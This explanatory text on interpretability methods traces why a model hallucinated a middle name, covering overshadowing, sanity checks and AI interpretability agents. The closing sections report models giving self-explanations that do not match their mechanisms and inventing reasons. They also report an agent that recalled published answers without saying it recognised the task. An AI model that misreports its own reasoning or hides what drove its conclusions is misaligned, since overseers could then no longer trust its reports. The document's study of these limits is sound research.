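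An influence search for "Rose" would therefore probably return pages about other people named Elena or Rose, along with some fragments that the method overrates. To find what led the model to "Rose" in particular, rather than to a middle name in general, the investigator can rank documents by their influence on "Rose" minus their influence on "Jane". Sindlinger and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction to compare right and wrong answers. Confirming the ranking would still require retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar.

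### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can also give the wrong fact when the right one is in its training data, because a more frequent association displaces it. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this knowledge overshadowing. In its example, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea names the politician Kim Jong Un, because the link from the country to its leader is so strong that "singer" has too little effect.

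They trained models on sequences of random tokens, in which a frequent and a rare pattern shared most of their wording. They then measured

R = p(frequent answer, given the rare prompt) / p(frequent answer, given the frequent prompt).

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of P, the number of frequent examples per rare one:

R = α log(P/P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. If R were 20% at a ratio of 5 to 1 and 40% at 25 to 1, it would be 60% at 125 to 1 (illustrative numbers). The line can hold only over a limited range, since a model can't give the wrong answer more than 100% of the time. R also rose when the patterns shared more wording and when the model was larger. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier found the same effects of imbalance and size in fine-tuned models.

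This explanation requires the training text to contain a rarer fact that "Rose" could displace. It would be plausible if the text contained one page about the chemist Elena Jane Marsh and hundreds about women named Elena Rose. Kalai and colleagues also treat facts that appear only once as the hardest to learn. But if the training text contains nothing about Marsh, "Rose" has nothing to overshadow and is just a guess.

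Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, used a method called PhantomCircuit to follow overshadowing through training. They trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token data and measured R after each pass. R often approached 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero. They attribute this to the loss, which at first comes mostly from the frequent pattern, so training mainly improves the model's predictions of that pattern. Once the model has learned it, the rare pattern makes up more of the remaining loss, and training begins to correct the errors. With more data, overshadowing began earlier and took longer to disappear.

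The recovery may not carry over to ordinary pretraining. The small models saw the same rare examples on every pass, so they could memorise the exceptions, whereas a large model may see a page about an obscure chemist only once or twice. Zhang and colleagues found more overshadowing in larger models, while Huang and colleagues found that larger models showed it earlier but also recovered sooner. Whether larger models overshadow more may therefore depend on when training stops.

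Huang and colleagues looked inside the network for connections that affected the logit difference between the rare and the frequent answer. As R fell, attention heads appeared that attended strongly to the word that differed between the two prompts. Some disappeared when R rose again. In one model, a head in layer 5 passed information about this word to the MLP in the same layer, where the right answer overtook the wrong one. In both models tested, disabling the highest-scoring 10% of these heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.

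Huang and colleagues could also restore the right answer by removing connections. They chose the number of connections to remove that gave that answer its largest lead, so this doesn't show that the removed connections caused the error. For Elena Marsh, the corresponding check would be whether any attention head at "Elena" attends to "chemist" and "Marsh" in the request, and whether disabling that head makes "Rose" more likely.

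*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* proposes that reasoning errors develop in a related sequence. Early in training, memorised links override the information in the prompt. Later, the model compresses frequent chains of steps into shortcuts.

### When the training data are closed

Most commercial developers don't publish their training data. *HALoGEN* (2025), which traced hallucinations from 14 models to training data, notes that this requires open models. For a closed model, an investigator can count names in public collections such as C4 or Dolma (the pretraining text for OLMo). Closed models probably learned from much of the same web text, so the relative frequencies of "Elena Rose" and "Elena Jane" may be informative. A zero count is weaker evidence, since the developer may have used private or licensed text.

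The prompt can provide further evidence. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for parts of a prompt that reproduce a false answer even when the rest changes. When asked to summarise a paper from its web address, GPT-4o instead described a famous paper on the Adam optimisation method. It often still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept parts of the address and replaced everything else, even with random tokens.

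For biographies, the new method chose fragments containing half of the prompt's tokens. These fragments brought back the false content in 29% of trials with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 17% with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Fragments chosen by standard attribution methods did so in at most 5%. The new method had an advantage in this test because it selects fragments for their ability to bring back the false content.

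With OLMo, Sun and colleagues could also check the training data. For each fragment, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false content. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment brought the error back. Frequent co-occurrence is therefore a reasonable explanation to consider for a closed model's error, although a correlation across many cases can't establish the cause of one word.

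For "Rose", the investigator can vary the first name, surname and profession together instead of changing one at a time. Ten first names, ten surnames and five professions give 500 prompts. In each, the investigator measures the log-odds of "Rose" against all other middle names, which leaves out the separate question of whether the model adds one. The averages for "chemist" might look like this (illustrative numbers):

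| | Surname "Marsh" | Other surnames |
|---|---|---|
| First name "Elena" | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Other first names | −1.5 | −1.6 |

"Elena" raises the log-odds by 6.5 when the surname is "Marsh" and by 6.4 when it isn't, so the full name adds only 0.1 to the effect of its parts. A difference of 3, especially one that appeared only for "chemist", would suggest a namesake. The investigator could then look for an Elena Rose Marsh in public records and scientific publications, even without access to the training data.

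## Testing a diagnosis before accepting it

By this stage, the investigator may favour one explanation for "Rose", such as that the model produced it because it had learned from reference works to open a biography with a full name. The prompt edits, layer readings and training data may all fit this explanation, but the investigator chose it after seeing them. New tests are better evidence, especially if the investigator writes down in advance which results would count against the explanation.

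### Five tests of a proposed cause

| Test | Applied to the biography-format claim | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause | Ask for a "description" instead of a "biography" | The model inserts a middle name just as often |
| Add it to a matched case | Ask for a biography of a chemist whose description had no middle name | The rate of middle names doesn't rise |
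| Make a random change of equal size | Subtract random directions as long as the "biography format" direction | They lower the rate about as much as the real one |
| Try new names and wordings | Repeat the removal test with 20 other invented chemists and several phrasings | The effect appears only for Elena Marsh, or only with the word "biography" |
| Check the rest of the output | Compare the other facts in the biography and the answers to unrelated questions | The model loses facts or writes worse text |

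In the earlier prompt edits, replacing "biography" with "description" lowered the logit difference between "Rose" and "Marsh" from 2.2 to 0.4. If these two tokens have nearly all the probability, the rate of "Rose" falls from 90% to 60% (all figures for this case are illustrative). The claim passes the first test, but most of the original rate remains. "Description" may trigger the same habit more weakly, or "Elena" may make "Rose" likely in any kind of text.

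The first test can also miss a true cause, because another pathway may still produce the word after the investigator disables the component that caused it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination. It is therefore worth disabling the suspected components together as well as one at a time.

Removal alone can also make a wrong diagnosis look right. If the investigator disables something the model needs for writing any name, "Rose" disappears along with every other name. The second test guards against this, because damaging the network is unlikely to make the model add a plausible middle name to a biography that had none.

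If the habit is general, removing it should also make the model less likely to write "Linus Carl Pauling" at the start of a biography, even though that name is correct. This drop follows from the claim, so it doesn't count as damage in the last test. The model should still give "Carl" when a user asks directly for Pauling's middle name.

Even if the claim passes all five tests, it has been tested only on whether the model inserts a middle name, not which name it chooses. If removing the biography format leaves the share of "Rose" among middle names unchanged, the claim should be only that the format made the model more likely to insert a middle name.

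### Plausible results from random networks

The third test is necessary because interpretability methods can produce convincing results where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The interpretability paper gives a similar example using BERT, an older language model, with randomised weights. A probe on its activations could still classify film reviews as positive or negative with some success, presumably because even a random network passes on information about which words are in the text.

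Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model describe each feature and tested whether the description could be used to pick out the words that activate it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. However, features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "Elena" is therefore weaker evidence that the model has learned something than one that responds to the openings of biographies in many wordings.

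Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they let the directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

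Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%. These results mean that a readable label and a successful edit are not enough to establish that "biography format" is a unit the model itself uses. Trained features are not useless, though, since the restricted versions still learned a great deal.

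*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests three controls: rotating the activations at random, resetting one block of the network to random weights, and shuffling the labels. For "Rose", the investigator might have found the "biography format" direction by subtracting the average activation on other requests from the average on requests for biographies. To test that direction, the investigator can shuffle which requests are labeled as biographies, compute a new direction, scale it to the same length as the original, and subtract it from the activations in the same way.

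A test against B shuffled directions can give a p-value no smaller than 1/(B + 1). If the real direction lowers the insertion rate more than all 20 shuffled directions do, p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With 99 shuffled directions, the same result gives 1%. The comparison is fair only if the shuffled directions get the same treatment as the real one. An investigator who tried 30 layers and kept the one with the largest effect has to search the same 30 layers for every shuffled direction.

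### Several explanations can fit the same behaviour

An explanation can beat every random control even when other explanations do equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that gave the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

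They also worked in the reverse order, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the step would. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one. Networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer explanations. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so the problem may be smaller for them, but nobody has shown that it goes away at that scale.

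The practical response is to look for a prompt on which the rival explanations disagree. Suppose there are two for "Rose":

- The biography format calls for some middle name, and "Elena" then makes "Rose" the most likely one.
- The model has stored "Elena Rose" as a pair, and a formal text such as a biography brings out the full pair.

Both explanations predict that "Rose" becomes rarer if the investigator changes either "biography" or "Elena". But their predictions differ for Nora Field, another invented chemist, if her name belongs to no such pair. The first explanation predicts more middle names in her biographies than in her descriptions, and the second predicts no difference. If no available test can distinguish two explanations, the investigator should report both.

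### Why asking the model is weak evidence

The model's explanation for writing "Rose" is not reliable evidence of the cause, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text. The explanation might be that biographies usually give a person's full name, which would sound just as plausible if it had nothing to do with the cause.

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other looked up the sum's last digit, which is 5 when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Both the description and the mechanism use the last digits, but the description leaves out the rough estimate. The researchers point out that the model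 learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while it learns to add through a separate process.

Models sometimes report on their internal states correctly. In 2025, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this by adding a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. The researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so these successes were not lucky guesses. When the researchers asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, it seemed to recognise the injection in just 2 of 50 trials.

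Another experiment in the paper is closer to the case of "Rose". The researchers asked the model for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, but forced its reply to be an unrelated word. When they then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. If they added the word's vector to the model's activations before the forced reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for thinking of it. Adding the vector after the reply did not have a similar effect.

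So the model's answer to "Did you mean to write that?" can depend on its activations before the word, which is a limited form of introspection. The reason it gave with the answer was false in these cases, because the researchers had supplied the word. For "Rose", a "yes" would at most confirm that the model favoured the name, and forced replay measures that directly.

The model's stated confidence is not a reliable check. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers when these were placed in the assistant's turn. The gap was 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", and 27 points when models chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8 and 22 points.

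In this experiment, the researchers placed each of a question's four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time. The model had not chosen most of these options, so the bias depends on which turn contains the answer, not on whether the model wrote it. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, their sum averaged 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's. Asking about "Rose" as if a user had suggested the name therefore reduces the overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

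### Giving the investigation to an AI agent

The tests above take many runs, so an investigator might hand them to an AI agent with interpretability tools. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). They gave it six tasks from published studies, in which researchers had identified the attention heads and MLPs involved and described what each one does. For each task, the agent received the list of components and 20 prompts. It proposed three to five hypotheses about each component, tested them with the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns, and revised them until it settled on a description. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

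The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. Its descriptions often agreed with the human ones, but it did no better overall than a single request to Claude with a fixed set of experimental results. The agreement is also hard to interpret because Claude may have already known the published findings. When the researchers asked Claude about the John and Mary task from the patching experiments, a standard example in the field, without giving it any data, it listed the layer and number of individual heads and their published roles. Claude had not mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. For another task, it guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

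To test how much the agent relied on evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed its tool results with shuffled ones. Accuracy on the John and Mary task barely changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's success. The stable accuracy before that point could come from memory or from recognising the pattern despite the shuffled results.

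The published descriptions were not always right. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no human-written answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. On this check, the agent's groupings did better than random ones on average but usually worse than the experts'.

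An agent that investigates "Rose" has no published answer to recall, but it could easily guess that biographies use full names. The investigator can repeat the shuffling test by giving the agent scrambled tool results. If it still reports a biography-format habit, its diagnosis doesn't depend on the evidence. The investigator can also give the agent a case with a planted cause, such as a model fine-tuned to add "Rose" after certain surnames. The agents in Haklay and colleagues' study also started with a list of the relevant components, so their results provide little evidence about whether an agent could find those components itself.

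### A short form for reporting a diagnosis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report the uncertainty of a finding, the controls, the scope of the claim and the alternatives they could not rule out. For a single word, this information fits in a short table. The investigator should attach the record kept for forced replay and a list of the analyses that showed no effect. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether the reported effect was the only one tested or the strongest of fifty.

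| Item | Example entry (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Claim | The biography format made the model more likely to insert a middle name after "Elena" |
| Comparison used | The same model and text, with "description" in place of "biography" |
| Rate with 95% interval | Middle name in 180 of 200 draws (90%, interval 85% to 93%), against 120 of 200 with "description" (60%, interval 53% to 67%) |
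| Interventions | Asking for a biography of Nora Field instead of a description raised her rate from 5% to 35%. Subtracting the "biography format" direction lowered Elena Marsh's rate from 90% to 65% |
| Controls | The largest drop from 99 shuffled-label directions was 4 points. Removing the format lowered the rate for 17 of 20 new names. Direct questions about documented middle names got the same answers as before |
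| What remains unexplained | Why the name was "Rose", why 60% of descriptions still had a middle name, and why three of the new names showed no effect |
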